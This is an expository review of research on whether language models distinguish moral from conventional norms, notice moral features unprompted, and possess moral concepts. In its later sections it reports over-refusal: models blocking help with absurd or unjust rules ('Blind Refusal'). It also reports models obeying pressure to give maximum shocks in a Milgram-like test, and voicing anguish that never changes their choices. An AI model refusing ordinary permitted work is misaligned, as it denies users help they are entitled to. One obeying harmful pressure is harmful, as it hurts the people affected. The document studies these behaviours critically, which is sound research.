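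The overall score doesn't show which standards the models confused. A model that is right on 85% of the 187 pairs makes about 28 errors, so it could get all 22 etiquette pairs wrong. People find morality and manners the hardest standards to separate, and the difference between them is the closest match to Turiel's contrast between hitting and wearing pyjamas.

Liga and colleagues also found that the models' answers often gave more weight to harm to others than to the same harm to oneself. Delphi's phrases didn't reliably mark this difference.

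### Asking Turiel's questions

A model could complete "is a matter of" correctly because words for morality often appear near words like "steal" and "mock". The moral/conventional task has the advantage that its questions about authority and generality don't need the word "moral", though psychologists dispute what it measures. Liga and colleagues cite Turiel's work as background to their categories but didn't base their test on his questions.

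The experiments closest to Turiel's in subject matter did not test whether models can tell moral from non-moral cases. In 2024 Aharoni and colleagues ran a modified "Moral Turing Test" on GPT-4. Hota and Jokinen, in *Conscience conflict*, describe it as a test of how human-like GPT-4's justifications seemed, and object that it put perceived quality ahead of sound moral reasoning.

Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, showed participants justifications for moral and non-moral choices, some written by people and some by LLMs. Participants could tell the human justifications from the LLM ones more often than chance, but less than 75% of the time. They were less likely to agree with a justification if they believed an AI had written it, regardless of who had written it. But they favoured the LLM justifications in particularly difficult moral scenarios.

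These results are about how people respond to a model's explanations. The experimenters decided beforehand which choices were moral, so the model never had to sort them. It could have justified a non-moral choice, such as which wallpaper to buy, as fluently as a moral one.

A researcher could easily put Turiel's questions to a model. But Kelly and colleagues found that permission also sways some people's judgements of harmful acts, so the researcher would need human answers to the same items and could mark the model wrong only where people largely agree.

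### Moral content in tweets and Reddit comments

Real text is messier than short phrases. In *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models*, Skórski and Landowska (2025) tested five LLMs on about 35,000 tweets and 18,000 Reddit comments that human annotators had labelled. The labels come from Moral Foundations Theory, which Haidt helped develop. The theory traces moral judgements to a few basic concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. A post such as "Everyone deserves equal access to healthcare regardless of income" counts as fairness.

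For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned DeBERTa, a much smaller network from Microsoft, on the labelled posts. They also tested a version of it on a platform it had not been trained on.

A model can make two kinds of error here. It can miss a moral comment, or it can raise a false alarm about a non-moral one. Recall is the share of moral comments that it catches. Claude Sonnet 4 had a recall of 82% on Reddit, so it missed 18 of every 100 moral comments. The table shows the error rates on Reddit for detecting any moral content at all, with a simple prompt and with a more elaborate one:

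| Model | Missed, simple prompt | False alarms, simple prompt | Missed, elaborate prompt | False alarms, elaborate prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18% | 37% | 7% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 18% | 37% | 2% | 79% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 35% | 24% | 31% | 34% |
| o4-mini | 41% | 20% | – | – |
| DeBERTa, trained on Reddit | 22% | 23% | – | – |
| DeBERTa, trained on the other platform | 31% | 25% | – | – |

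DeBERTa takes no prompt. The table omits the published figures for o4-mini with the elaborate prompt because they are identical to those for Claude 3.5 Haiku in every row, which is probably a copying error.

Skórski and Landowska conclude that LLMs systematically under-detect moral content. This fits the two OpenAI models, but the Claude models wrongly flagged more comments as moral than they missed. The paper's most striking figure, a miss rate of 58% to 90%, is for identifying loyalty or sanctity, not moral content in general. If a model labels a post praising soldiers as care when the annotators chose loyalty, it has missed the loyalty but still found the moral content.

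The comparison also favours the fine-tuned DeBERTa, which trained on four fifths of the labelled comments and could learn how these annotators applied the scheme, while the LLMs had only a prompt. On Reddit, the average of the two error rates is 22% for DeBERTa and 27% for Sonnet 4. DeBERTa's average rises to 28% when it is trained on Twitter instead, which removes its lead. On Twitter, DeBERTa trained on Reddit keeps a small lead, with 21% against Sonnet 4's 24%. Much of the "gap" in the title may therefore reflect familiarity with one set of annotators.

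Some of the errors may also come from the labels. The researchers counted a comment as moral if even one annotator had marked it with a foundation, so a model that agreed with the majority would sometimes be scored as missing a foundation. They also treated comments labelled "thin morality" as having no foundation. That label is for moral judgements that don't rest on any particular foundation, so flagging "he was wrong to do that" could be scored as a false alarm.

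The test also differs a little from sorting, because it measures whether a text expresses a moral concern rather than whether the situation it describes is a moral matter. A person can call pineapple on pizza a sacrilege, or report a theft without using any moral language. The results are good evidence that 2025 models could find moral language when asked, though with many errors, and weaker evidence about how well they sort cases.

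### What a linear probe can find

Researchers can also look for the distinction inside a network. As a network processes a sentence, it holds a long list of numbers after each layer, known as its hidden state. A linear probe, the simplest version of the classifier suggested earlier for Delphi, multiplies each number in the list by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

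$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state, $w$ is the list of weights, $b$ is a constant and $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts only $w$ and $b$, not the network. If the probe can tell moral from neutral sentences that it wasn't trained on, the hidden state contains information that separates them.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained six probes of this kind, one for each of the five foundations and one for liberty, on models from the Allen Institute's OLMo family. Each probe learned from 32 pairs of sentences. Each pair matched a sentence with moral content to a neutral one on the same topic, with a similar length and structure. All six probes reached 100% accuracy on held-out sentences, each at its best layer.

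This is less impressive than it sounds. Each probe has 2,049 adjustable numbers and only 64 training sentences, so it could probably fit the training set even with shuffled labels. The held-out sentences are the real test, but there were only 16 for each foundation. Reblitz-Richardson notes that a perfect score on 16 is compatible with a true accuracy as low as 79%.

Better evidence comes from running the same probes on copies of one model saved early in its training. Before training, when its parameters were random, accuracy was 51%, about chance. It rose to 73% after 1,000 steps and 97% after 5,000. Nobody had given the model moral labels, so it must have learned the difference from predicting ordinary text.

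Reblitz-Richardson mainly wanted to know how the six probes relate to each other. A probe's weights define a direction in the space of hidden states. The cosine of the angle between two directions measures how similar they are, with 1 meaning the same direction and 0 meaning a right angle. The six moral directions had an average cosine of about 0.26, which corresponds to an angle of about 75 degrees. Reblitz-Richardson also trained six probes in the same way on non-moral concepts, such as tense, grammaticality, sentiment and topic. Their average cosine was 0.013, which corresponds to almost a right angle.

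So the moral foundations have something in common inside the model that this set of non-moral concepts doesn't. It may be emotional charge rather than morality, since moral sentences tend to be emotionally charged and Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that the study has no control for this. The study also doesn't show whether the model distinguishes moral wrongs from other misconduct, because the probes separate moral sentences from neutral ones. A probe that responded to any kind of misconduct would pass, even if it couldn't tell a theft from a rude remark.

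Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, used a more suitable comparison. They collected about 200 one-sentence scenarios for each of the five foundations, and about 200 more in which somebody breaks a social convention, a category from Turiel's work. For each foundation, they averaged the model's hidden states over the moral scenarios and subtracted the average over the convention scenarios, which gives a direction from convention towards that moral concern. They did this for 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and checked whether Reddit posts with moral labels scored higher along these directions than posts in a comparison group.

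The moral posts scored higher, but not by much. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen moral post scores higher than a randomly chosen post from the comparison group, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Every combination of foundation and base model (a model trained only on text, without further tuning) had an AUC above 0.55, but the best base model averaged only 0.66. These figures are on the high side because the researchers measured the separation between the groups at the layer where it was largest for each combination.

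Yu and colleagues conclude that moral structure emerges from predicting text alone. That is plausible, since the base models already show it, but an AUC of 0.66 means that the "moral" post scores lower than the comparison post in about a third of pairs. It also isn't clear that the comparison posts report breaches of convention, because the paper sometimes calls them "Social Norm" posts and sometimes non-moral ones.

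Further training can also weaken the separation. Qwen2.5-7B had the strongest separation of the base models but lost some of it on all five foundations after its developers tuned it to follow instructions. In Llama-3.1-8B, the same kind of tuning made the separation on care much stronger. Results for one company's model therefore don't reliably predict results for another's.

### Information that is present but not used

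A probe can show that information is present in a network without showing that the network uses it. For example, a probe can recover the tense of a sentence about a theft, but the model may condemn the theft equally in the past and the present tense. Similarly, a probe could distinguish moral from conventional offences in a model whose verdicts didn't depend on the difference. Reblitz-Richardson makes this point about the OLMo probes, and calls some early attempts to test whether the information is used preliminary.

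To test whether a network uses some information, researchers have to change it and see whether the output changes. Yu and colleagues did this by "steering", which means adding a direction to the hidden state while the model answers a questionnaire about moral values. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and moral foundation, the answers on that foundation shifted roughly in proportion to the strength of the steering. Adding the direction therefore changes the models' answers, but this doesn't show that the direction has much effect without steering.

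Liga and colleagues ran the more telling experiment, removing components that the models already used. They started with attention heads, the parts of a network that carry information from earlier words to later ones. To find the heads that affect a moral verdict, they copied each head's output from a run on one version of a pair into a run on the other and measured how much the answer changed. They picked ten heads in each model this way and tested them on the new pairs.

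These heads didn't account for a larger share of the effect on moral pairs than on pairs about etiquette, prudence and the rest, as they would if they were specifically moral. The share for moral pairs divided by the share for the others was 1.00 (confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07) when the prompt ended with the word "morally", and 0.90 without it. Removing the heads' output weakened the models' preference for the better version by a fifth to a quarter, and by as much on the other norms as on the moral ones. On 400 scenarios from the ETHICS dataset, which the researchers hadn't written, removing the heads reduced the difference between acceptable and unacceptable conduct by 37% to 39%, compared with 1% to 3% for ten heads chosen at random.

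These models judge a theft, a rude remark and a risky shortcut with largely the same internal processes. They still represent which cases are moral, and this information has a small effect on their verdicts. In the eight smallest models, the researchers found the direction associated with moral words and either removed it or replaced it with the direction for another standard. In seven of the eight, the preference for the better version of a moral pair then fell by 2% to 11%, while the preference on other pairs fell by less or not at all.

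These models therefore fall between the two imaginary networks compared earlier, the sorter and the blind model. When asked for the kind of norm, they choose the right word 81% to 92% of the time, so that information must reach the output, but it has little effect when the prompt asks for a verdict. This isn't obviously a defect, since people may judge in a similar way, and some psychologists think that moral judgement is one application of a general capacity for evaluating conduct. Still, we can learn little about how a model judges from its success at sorting.

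### Familiar items and changing prompts

Models may do well on these tests because the test items were in their training text. Turiel's stock examples are the most likely to have been there, since many discussions of the moral/conventional task repeat them along with the expected answers. A model's answer that hitting would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it might only repeat a summary of Turiel's results.

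The worry is weaker for the tests described here. Liga and colleagues wrote their pairs for the study, after the models had finished training. The Twitter and Reddit labels were public before the release of the LLMs that Skórski and Landowska tested, but a model that had memorised them is unlikely to have wrongly flagged 37% of the non-moral comments. Yu and colleagues started from a set of scenarios published in 2015, which may well have been in the models' training data. But gpt-5-mini, an OpenAI model, wrote most of the scenarios in their test in the same style, and people then reviewed them.

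That solution has a drawback, because an LLM that writes a scenario about cruelty will tend to produce a typical one, such as a teenager laughing at a stranger who has dropped some groceries, and typical cases may be easy for another LLM to classify. Reblitz-Richardson's sentences also came from an LLM, Claude Sonnet 4.6. When Reblitz-Richardson derived directions from 30 of the published scenarios instead, they resembled the original directions only slightly, with cosines between 0.07 and 0.21. With only five scenarios per foundation, some of the difference is noise, but the result suggests that a direction depends a good deal on the sentences used to find it.

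Learning from text that stealing is a moral matter is no more cheating than a child's learning it from adults. Contamination matters only if a model can sort just the cases it has already met. A researcher could check this by testing the model on invented customs. Suppose that everyone in a made-up town rings a blue bell before noon, and one resident doesn't bother. This is a breach of convention. Now suppose that the bell tells a blind neighbour when it is safe to cross the tram line. The act and the custom are the same, but failing to ring the bell is now a moral matter, and the model can't have read the answer in a textbook.

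The wording of the prompt is a more serious worry, because there is direct evidence that it affects results. In Skórski and Landowska's test, the elaborate prompt cut Sonnet 4's misses on Reddit but raised its false alarms by more, so its average error rose from 27% to 35%. The prompt mostly made the model more likely to call a comment moral, and didn't make it better at telling moral comments from non-moral ones.

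F1, the usual summary score, can hide this. It combines recall with precision (the share of flagged posts that really are moral), and Skórski and Landowska report that elaborate prompts generally improved it. On Twitter, Sonnet 4's F1 rose from 0.88 to 0.90, but its false alarms also rose, from 33% to 60%. The published error rates imply that about 79% of the tweets count as moral, so a program that called every tweet moral would score 0.88. Some of Sonnet 4's improvement therefore came from labelling more tweets moral.

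Single words in a prompt can also matter. Liga and colleagues examined features, which are recurring patterns of activity that a separate program extracts from a network. They found that the features that had seemed to track moral content mostly responded to the word "morally" or "ethically" at the end of the prompt. A sorting test that uses the word "moral" in its questions may therefore measure the model's response to that word rather than to the case. A fair test would present each case in several wordings, with and without the word, and report how often the model's answer changed.

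Another limitation is that Liga and colleagues gave even the instruction-tuned models plain text to complete, without the chat format in which people normally use them. A model that ranks "etiquette" above "morality" as the next word might still tell a user in a conversation that interrupting a speaker is morally wrong, especially if the user seems upset about it.

None of the four studies tested the strongest current models, such as the flagships that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released in 2026. The networks whose internals researchers examined have at most 70 billion parameters and publicly available weights. The newest LLMs in Skórski and Landowska's comparison date from spring 2025. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 appear in the studies only as tools for writing test sentences or describing features. The newest models would probably sort clear cases better, since much smaller ones already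 do this well. It is harder to predict how they would handle disputed cases, or whether their answers would change less with the wording of the prompt.

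## Do language models notice moral features when nobody asks?

A model that sorts cases correctly on request may still miss a moral problem during an ordinary task, when nobody has told it to look for one. Most tests can't detect this failure, because a researcher has already chosen each case for its moral interest and removed nearly everything else.

### What a vignette gives away

*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) describes how the writer of a vignette, a short written case of this sort, does part of the reader's work. The writer keeps only the details that plainly matter, describes them with verbs such as "steal" or "lie", and ends by asking what somebody should do. Readers also expect a storyteller to mention things for a reason, so they can assume that the remaining details are important. Delphi's one-line inputs, such as "Mowing the lawn late at night", are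 the extreme case of this selection.

In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to mid-2025 that evaluate the moral competence of LLMs. They judged that all of them, with one possible exception, used prepared cases of this kind. In 66 (96%), the cases also stayed the same however the model answered. All but one asked for verdicts. Only 23 (33%) looked at whether models can weigh the morally relevant features of a case, and some of these did so indirectly, by changing a scenario and checking whether the verdict changed. Three tested whether a model can tell that it needs more information.

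Snoswell and his co-authors compare this to doing 99% of the work for the model and testing it on the last 1%, though the percentages are figurative. All three also worked on *Discerning What Matters*, so the survey isn't independent support for that study's premise. Their count is still believable, because most of the tests described so far fit it. Even Skórski and Landowska, who used Reddit comments that nobody wrote for a test, instructed the models to look for moral content.

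The possible exception is a 2021 paper by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, in which software agents play text-based adventure games where most rooms and objects have no moral interest. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, a review by the research group behind the survey, reports that guiding the agents with a model of common-sense morality reduced their immoral behaviour by 39% without making them worse at the games. But the researchers ran the morality model on the agent's candidate actions at every step, so the model never had to work out for itself when a moral question had come up.

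### Finding moral features among irrelevant details

Kilov and colleagues divided moral competence into five abilities: picking out the morally relevant features of a situation, weighing their importance, giving reasons why they matter, reaching an overall judgement, and recognising what further information would help. They tested six LLMs on all five: GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3.3, and DeepSeek V3.

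One experiment used twelve published vignettes, including the story of Heinz, who can't afford the drug that would save his wife. The researchers also asked 22 members of the public to answer three vignettes each, and kept the best human answer to each vignette. Then 590 other people compared pairs of answers and said which was better on each of the five abilities.

For the other experiment, the researchers took twelve scenarios from an unpublished collection, so that they could not have been in any model's training data. The researchers had GPT-4o remove morally loaded wording, and the scenarios include details that are irrelevant to the decision. Twelve professional philosophers and another 22 members of the public answered the scenarios, and 586 people compared the answers.

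The researchers turned the comparisons into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking competitors from the results of their matches. If the human answers have a score of 0 and an LLM has a score of $\beta$, the LLM's chance of winning a comparison with the human answer is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta}}$$

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score for picking out moral features fell from 0.14 on the published vignettes to −0.35 on the new scenarios. Its chance of beating the human answer therefore fell from 53% to 41%. The same conversion for the other models gives:

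| Model | Chance of beating the human answer, published vignettes | Chance of beating the human answer, new scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No clear difference |
| o1 | 56% | No clear difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No clear difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | No clear difference | No clear difference |

Four of the six models beat the human answers on the published vignettes, but none did on the new scenarios. The models were weaker mostly in the early steps, though Claude and Gemini were also worse at weighing the features of the new scenarios. No model differed clearly from people in giving reasons or reaching a conclusion, and Gemini was better at spotting missing information.

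### One scenario

In one of the new scenarios, Ethan volunteers for a cat rescue and visits a home to see whether it would suit a cat. He reports that it wouldn't. He also tells his boss what he saw there, and she tells him not to tell anyone else. The story ends by asking what further action he should take, if any. The table sorts its details in a way that most readers would probably accept:

| Detail | Does it matter to what Ethan should do? |
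|---|---|
| The three young children are thin and their clothes are threadbare | Yes, because it could be a sign of neglect, or only of poverty |
| Boxes and bags cover the floors | Possibly, as part of the same picture |
| The children try to hug Ethan, a stranger | Possibly, though some children are just friendly |
| His boss tells him to keep quiet | Yes, because silence could leave the children at risk |
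| It is warm, it has rained, and a train passes | No |
| Ethan is bisexual, slim and tall | No |

A conventional vignette might read: "Ethan suspects a couple of neglecting their children, but his boss has ordered him to keep quiet. Should he report them?" This version states both the suspicion of neglect and the conflict. In the longer version, the reader has to infer neglect from the children's thinness and see that the cat, which takes up most of Ethan's attention, no longer matters. A careful reader would also note that a mistaken report could hurt a family whose only problem is money.

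### How far to trust the result

The comparison favored the humans in one way. For each vignette, the researchers chose the human answer with the fullest and most persuasive justification from about five people's answers, but they used the first answer each model gave.

The scores are also relative to human answers, which different people wrote in the two experiments, so the models' scores could have fallen partly because the second group wrote better answers. Although there were hundreds of raters, each model's score rests on only twelve answers per experiment. The statistical tests measure how raters felt about those answers and are much weaker evidence of how the model would handle other cases. The published version, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026), adds that all the new scenarios concern dilemmas between individuals.

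The raters may not have been reliable judges either. On average, 73% of the raters of a comparison in the second experiment chose the more popular answer. If eight people chose at random, the more popular answer would get about 64% of their votes on average. The philosophers' answers did no better than the public's on any of the five abilities, so either training in ethics doesn't help with such cases or lay raters don't reward what it adds. Kilov and colleagues also acknowledge that differences in writing style may have influenced the raters.

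GPT-4o's result calls for extra caution because the model had edited the scenarios and might interpret its own phrasing more easily. All six models are also old by 2026 standards.

Finally, the study only partly tests whether models notice moral features unasked. The instructions told each model to expect questions about the "moral aspects" of a story and asked for up to five morally relevant features. The model had to find the features itself, but the instructions implied that there were some. In a stricter test, Ethan would paste in his notes and ask for a tidy report on whether the home suits a cat, and the researchers would check whether the assistant mentioned the children.

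### Newer models and noisier cases

Kilov, Guyot and other members of the same group reached a more optimistic conclusion in a 2026 follow-up, *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*. They built MORPH-1K, a set of 1,000 vignettes written by GPT-5.4, and asked eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to list the morally relevant features of each. Then they asked again after adding an emotional story, irrelevant details or an unrelated chat. If a model understands what matters in a case, these additions shouldn't change its list.

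The emotional stories came from *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026), which had found that such stories change models' verdicts. On 500 questions from Delphi's Norm Bank, an unpleasant story made the small model Qwen3-4B more than 20% more likely on average to answer "It's wrong". Three of the four models tested had only 3 or 4 billion parameters, and the fourth, GPT-4.1, showed no significant change on these questions.

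Kilov, Guyot and colleagues compared pairs of lists by using a separate network to turn each list into a vector, then taking the cosine between the two vectors. Lists from unrelated vignettes had an average similarity of 0.61, which served as a baseline. The eight models' lists with and without noise had average similarities between 0.80 and 0.86. A much weaker model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, scored close to the baseline in several conditions, so the measure can detect a failure. Noise often changed the number of features a model listed, which the researchers interpret as a change in format rather than content.

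The average can hide an important omission, though. Suppose a model lists five features of Ethan's case, and after the noise it repeats four of them word for word but drops the thin children. Each repeated feature has a similarity of 1. If the closest remaining match for the missing one scores 0.6, the average is

$$\frac{4 \times 1 + 0.6}{5} = 0.92$$

This is higher than any of the eight models' averages, even though the model has lost the most important feature. The researchers also pooled three answers per case, so a feature counted even if a model mentioned it only once. They point out that a model that gave the same generic list for every case would look perfectly stable.

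The base cases were also easier than Ethan's. The researchers scored the vignettes with a dictionary of moral vocabulary and favoured the highest-scoring ones. The stories therefore still contained plenty of moral words after the noise was added, whereas the 2025 study removed such words. So we have decent evidence that 2026 models aren't easily distracted from a moral problem that the text makes obvious. We don't know whether they now match people on the harder scenarios, because MORPH-1K has no human answers to compare with and again asks for moral features outright.

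### Condemning an act and then helping with it

Noticing moral features matters mainly because it should affect what a model does. *Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?*, a preprint, describes two experiments on this, using taboo acts that hurt nobody, much like those in Haidt's stories. In the judgement experiment, GPT-4o, o1-preview and GPT-5 responded much as people do, but were slightly more lenient. A model's rating of how wrong an act was depended on its answer about how much the act would bother it, not on its answer about how harmful the act was.

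In the other experiment, GPT-5 acted as an agent and received direct requests to help with such acts. It consistently condemned the acts but often helped anyway. It always refused when the user's intent was openly malicious.

The researchers see the gap as a serious limitation, since the model doesn't reliably act on its moral evaluations. But GPT-5's behaviour can be read more favourably, because condemning something is often a poor reason to obstruct it. A librarian who thinks it wrong to eat a pet can still fetch a book on the subject, and most people would think worse of one who refused. GPT-5's refusals follow a moral distinction too, but it seems to be between malicious and harmless requests rather than between wrong and acceptable acts.

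The gap between a model's verdicts and its behaviour is a reason not to use one to predict the other. Liga and colleagues found that a model's information about the kind of norm had little effect on its verdicts, and here the verdict has little effect on whether the model helps. Testing whether GPT-5 uses a moral distinction when deciding whether to help would require requests that are wrong but not malicious, such as a worried father's request for help reading his adult daughter's diary. If GPT-5 helped with this as readily as with cooking the dog, its refusals would depend on hostile intent alone.

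The wording of a request can also create a gap like this. Himmelreich's *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) examines why GPT-4o had seemed reluctant to sacrifice one person to save several in the trolley problem. When asked "Should I…?", the model often refused because of its safety training. When asked "Is it morally permissible…?", it favoured the sacrifice in 99% of its answers. A refusal therefore isn't good evidence that a model would judge an act wrong.

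### Requests with a moral problem inside them

The tests that come closest to showing whether a model notices moral problems unprompted give it a task with a moral problem inside it. *Same prompt, different morals* (The Decoder, 2026) describes Benedict Brady's Philosophy Bench, which has 100 such scenarios. In one, a vice-president of sales demands confidential customer data before a deadline. In another, a doctor wants to bypass the protocol to get a minor into a cancer study. Anthropic's Claude models refused tasks rather than lie, while xAI's Grok did almost anything the user wanted.

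A model that refuses to hand over the data because it is confidential has noticed the problem. A model that hands it over may have missed the problem, or seen it and decided to obey, and we can't tell which from the outcome alone. So the difference between Claude and Grok may have more to do with how readily each obeys than with what each notices. The scoring is also questionable because three LLMs from companies with models in the test decided the results by majority vote.

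Pihlakas and Dagohoy (2026), in *Open-source LLMs administer maximum electric shocks in a Milgram-like obedience experiment*, tested 11 models over longer interactions. They adapted Stanley Milgram's experiments of the 1960s, in which a researcher urged volunteers to give another person what they believed were increasingly painful shocks. Models went up to the maximum shock. But a person receiving shocks is hard to overlook, so the result is mainly about obedience under pressure. To study noticing in a long task, a researcher would have to make the moral feature as easy to miss as Ethan's thin children, and then read what the agent wrote along the way.

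### Moralising where there is no moral question

All the scenarios in these tests contain a moral problem, so a model could pass any of the tests by finding one in everything. A proper test of noticing would also include cases that raise no moral question.

Delphi's answer about ketchup on a salad and Claude Sonnet 4's false alarms on Reddit are some evidence of this error. Researchers asked for a judgement in both tests, so neither result shows how often a model moralises when nobody asks.

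Pattison (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, measured something closer. He tested how 18 model configurations responded to users who wanted help getting round a rule that didn't deserve obedience, because the authority behind it was illegitimate, the rule was unjust or absurd, or the case was a justified exception. The models refused 75.4% of these requests, even though the requests raised no separate safety concern. In 57.5% of cases they engaged with the reason the rule lacked force. If both figures are shares of all the responses, then in at least 32.9% of them the model engaged with that reason and refused anyway.

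Suppose a block of flats bans hanging washing on balconies on Tuesdays because a former chairman disliked the sight of it, and a resident asks a language model how to dry a shirt there without anyone seeing. A model that refuses to help is treating a pointless convention as if it had moral authority.

Pattison's figure captures more than over-moralising. Many of his cases do raise a moral question, and in these the model's mistake is siding with an unjust rule. A model may also refuse without treating the rule as moral, because its developers trained it to be cautious about rule-breaking in general. Another LLM, GPT-5.4, classified the responses, so the percentages depend on how it interpreted them.

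Models can also express moral concern that seems to have no effect on their decisions. Harvard's Ash Center describes models that voice anguish over a dilemma and then almost always decide it the same way, which the researchers call "shedding crocodile tears". Consistency alone doesn't prove that the concern is empty, since a doctor with firm principles may always make the same decision and still find it painful. But a user who takes the anguish as a sign of careful deliberation could be mistaken.

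None of these studies gives models ordinary requests with no moral problem and counts the unprompted moral remarks. A researcher could do this with a second version of Ethan's notes, in which the home is just as untidy but the children are well fed and his boss only wants the form by Friday. In both versions, Ethan would ask only for a report on the cat. The model would score a miss if it didn't mention the children in the original notes, and a false alarm if it warned about neglect in the second version.

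## Would correct sorting show that a machine has moral concepts?

Fairly small language models can usually sort short phrases correctly by whether they concern morality, etiquette or prudence. If a seven-year-old did as well, most people would say that she knew what morality was. Whether we should say the same of a model depends on how sorting relates to having moral concepts. Sorting correctly may be sufficient, so that anything that can do it must have the concepts. Independently of that, it may be necessary, so that nothing can have the concepts without being able to sort.

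### Having a concept as being able to use it

On the account in Semler's thesis on artificial moral agency, a person has a concept if they can use it appropriately and accurately, even if they can't explain it. Someone can sort fruits from other foods without knowing why they count as fruits. For morality, Semler suggests looking at whether a person can tell moral norms from conventional ones, because this involves knowing that morality is a domain of its own.

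Semler's thesis presents sorting moral cases from non-moral ones as a useful way to think about moral concepts and treats success as good evidence of having them, though a footnote allows that it may not be the best or only test. Semler's later journal article, *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (2025), says that having moral concepts plausibly requires this ability "at the very least", but Semler never called it sufficient.

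The article also suggests a more demanding test from the philosopher Gareth Evans, based on the idea that people who have concepts can recombine them. Anyone who can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary, for example, should also be able to think that cats are cute and dogs are scary.

The same test works for moral concepts. Suppose a system labels breaking a promise "moral" and shaking hands with the left hand "conventional". Someone with the concept of moral wrongness can do this and can also understand a visitor who says a left-handed handshake is morally wrong. They know the visitor means more than "rude" and probably thinks the handshake would be wrong even in a country where nobody minded. Even if they think the visitor is mistaken, they know what the mistake is. A system that had only learned to attach "moral" to promises and "conventional" to handshakes could sort a list of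 such cases perfectly without understanding the visitor's remark.

Wrongness is also connected to blame, excuses and apologies. Suppose Lena rides off on a bicycle that she believes is hers. Someone who understands wrongness will see that she is hardly to blame, that she still has to return the bicycle, and that she would be to blame if she kept it after finding out. A machine could correctly sort taking someone's bicycle as a moral matter without recognising any of this, so a perfect score on a sorting test is not sufficient for having moral concepts. Handling the excuses and the visitor correctly as well would be better evidence, and researchers can ask a chatbot about those as easily as they can ask it to sort cases.

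### What Semler grants to language models

In a thesis, Semler accepts that language models can tell moral violations from conventional ones by learning statistical patterns, but denies that they are moral agents. These claims are compatible because moral agency requires much more than sorting. Semler defines a moral agent as a genuine source of moral action, something that can do wrong and not merely cause harm. Such an agent must act intentionally, out of beliefs, desires and intentions, and Semler argues that existing AI systems have none of these. If Semler is right, a model that sorted every case perfectly would still not be a moral agent.

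It is less clear whether Semler thinks language models have moral concepts. In one passage of the thesis, Semler lists moral concepts among the things AI systems lack, but a longer discussion leaves the matter open. The main worry in that discussion is that a system may learn the wrong features. A program that separates photographs of dogs and cats may rely on background details, so that a small change to the picture fools it but would not fool a person. A hiring program that favours men has learned a faulty concept of a good employee. Similarly, a program that separates moral cases from non-moral ones may respond to the word "steal" rather than to theft.

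Semler also gives reasons for optimism. People acquire concepts in different ways, and a blind person's concept of an apple probably differs from a sighted person's. Semler thinks a chatbot with the right further training is more likely to have moral concepts than the model it was built from.

The worry that a model relies on the wrong features is a good one because researchers can test it. If a model relies on the word "steal", it will wrongly count a shopper who "steals a glance" as a moral case and miss a treasurer who "borrows" from the club's funds without asking. The worry shows that a score on typical cases is weak evidence that a model has the concept, but not that a model can't have it.

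Semler cites a more sweeping objection by Stoljar and Zhang. If ChatGPT says that the best bananas grow in the tropics, its evidence consists of facts about how people use the word "banana". No such fact entails anything about bananas, so the model can't have correctly inferred its answer from that evidence. One could similarly argue that facts about how people use the word "wrong" don't entail that any act is wrong.

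Patterns in how people use a word can be evidence about the world even though they don't entail facts about it. People mostly use the word "banana" to say true things about bananas, so patterns in its use are evidence about where bananas grow. Someone who has only read about the tropics relies on similar evidence. The argument against relying on word use is stronger for moral words, because whole societies have misapplied "wrong", but that gives more reason to doubt a model's moral verdicts than its grasp of what "wrong" means.

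### The chatbot that sorts but doesn't notice

Semler gives the example of a chatbot that, when a user asks, can classify breaking a promise as violating a moral norm and a left-handed handshake as violating a conventional one. But it can't pick up on the same features when they occur in a conversation. In Semler's view, this chatbot has moral concepts but lacks sensitivity to ethical considerations, which is roughly what noticing means here.

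Suppose a user writes to a chatbot, "I promised my sister I'd drive the van on Saturday, but I've got concert tickets. Write her a cheerful text to get me out of it." The chatbot writes the text and never mentions the promise. If the user then asks what kind of norm forbids breaking promises, the chatbot answers correctly.

Most people would say that a birdwatcher who can pick out the kestrel from a set of photographs but never spots one in the field has the concept of a kestrel and is just bad at spotting them. This supports Semler's view that such a chatbot has the concept when the moral feature is hard to see, as with the thin children in the cat-rescue story. But the message about the van contains the word "promised". If a chatbot regularly failed to connect that word with anything it says about promises elsewhere, we would have reason to doubt that it can use the concept appropriately,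 which is Semler's own standard.

The chatbot may also have detected the promise but left it unmentioned for the sake of tact. A researcher could test this by asking it afterwards whether anything in the message mattered morally, or by changing the promise to a vague plan and checking whether the draft changes.

Semler also requires sensitivity to be consistent across tasks. If a user asks for code to break into a website, a sensitive system will notice the user's purpose even though its task is programming. Some older machines discussed in the thesis fall far short of this. MedEthEx, a program for medical dilemmas, weighed three duties (respecting the patient's autonomy, doing good and avoiding harm), but a person first had to recognise how far each was at stake and enter that into the program.

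### From noticing a feature to treating it as a reason

After noticing a feature, an agent still has to treat it as a reason for or against doing something. In Semler's example, Aleks can take a quick way home that will injure a bystander or a longer way that will hurt nobody. He notices the feature if he identifies the bystander's injury as morally relevant. He treats it as a reason if it counts, for him, against taking the quick way. Aleks could recognise that the injury is morally relevant and still give it no weight.

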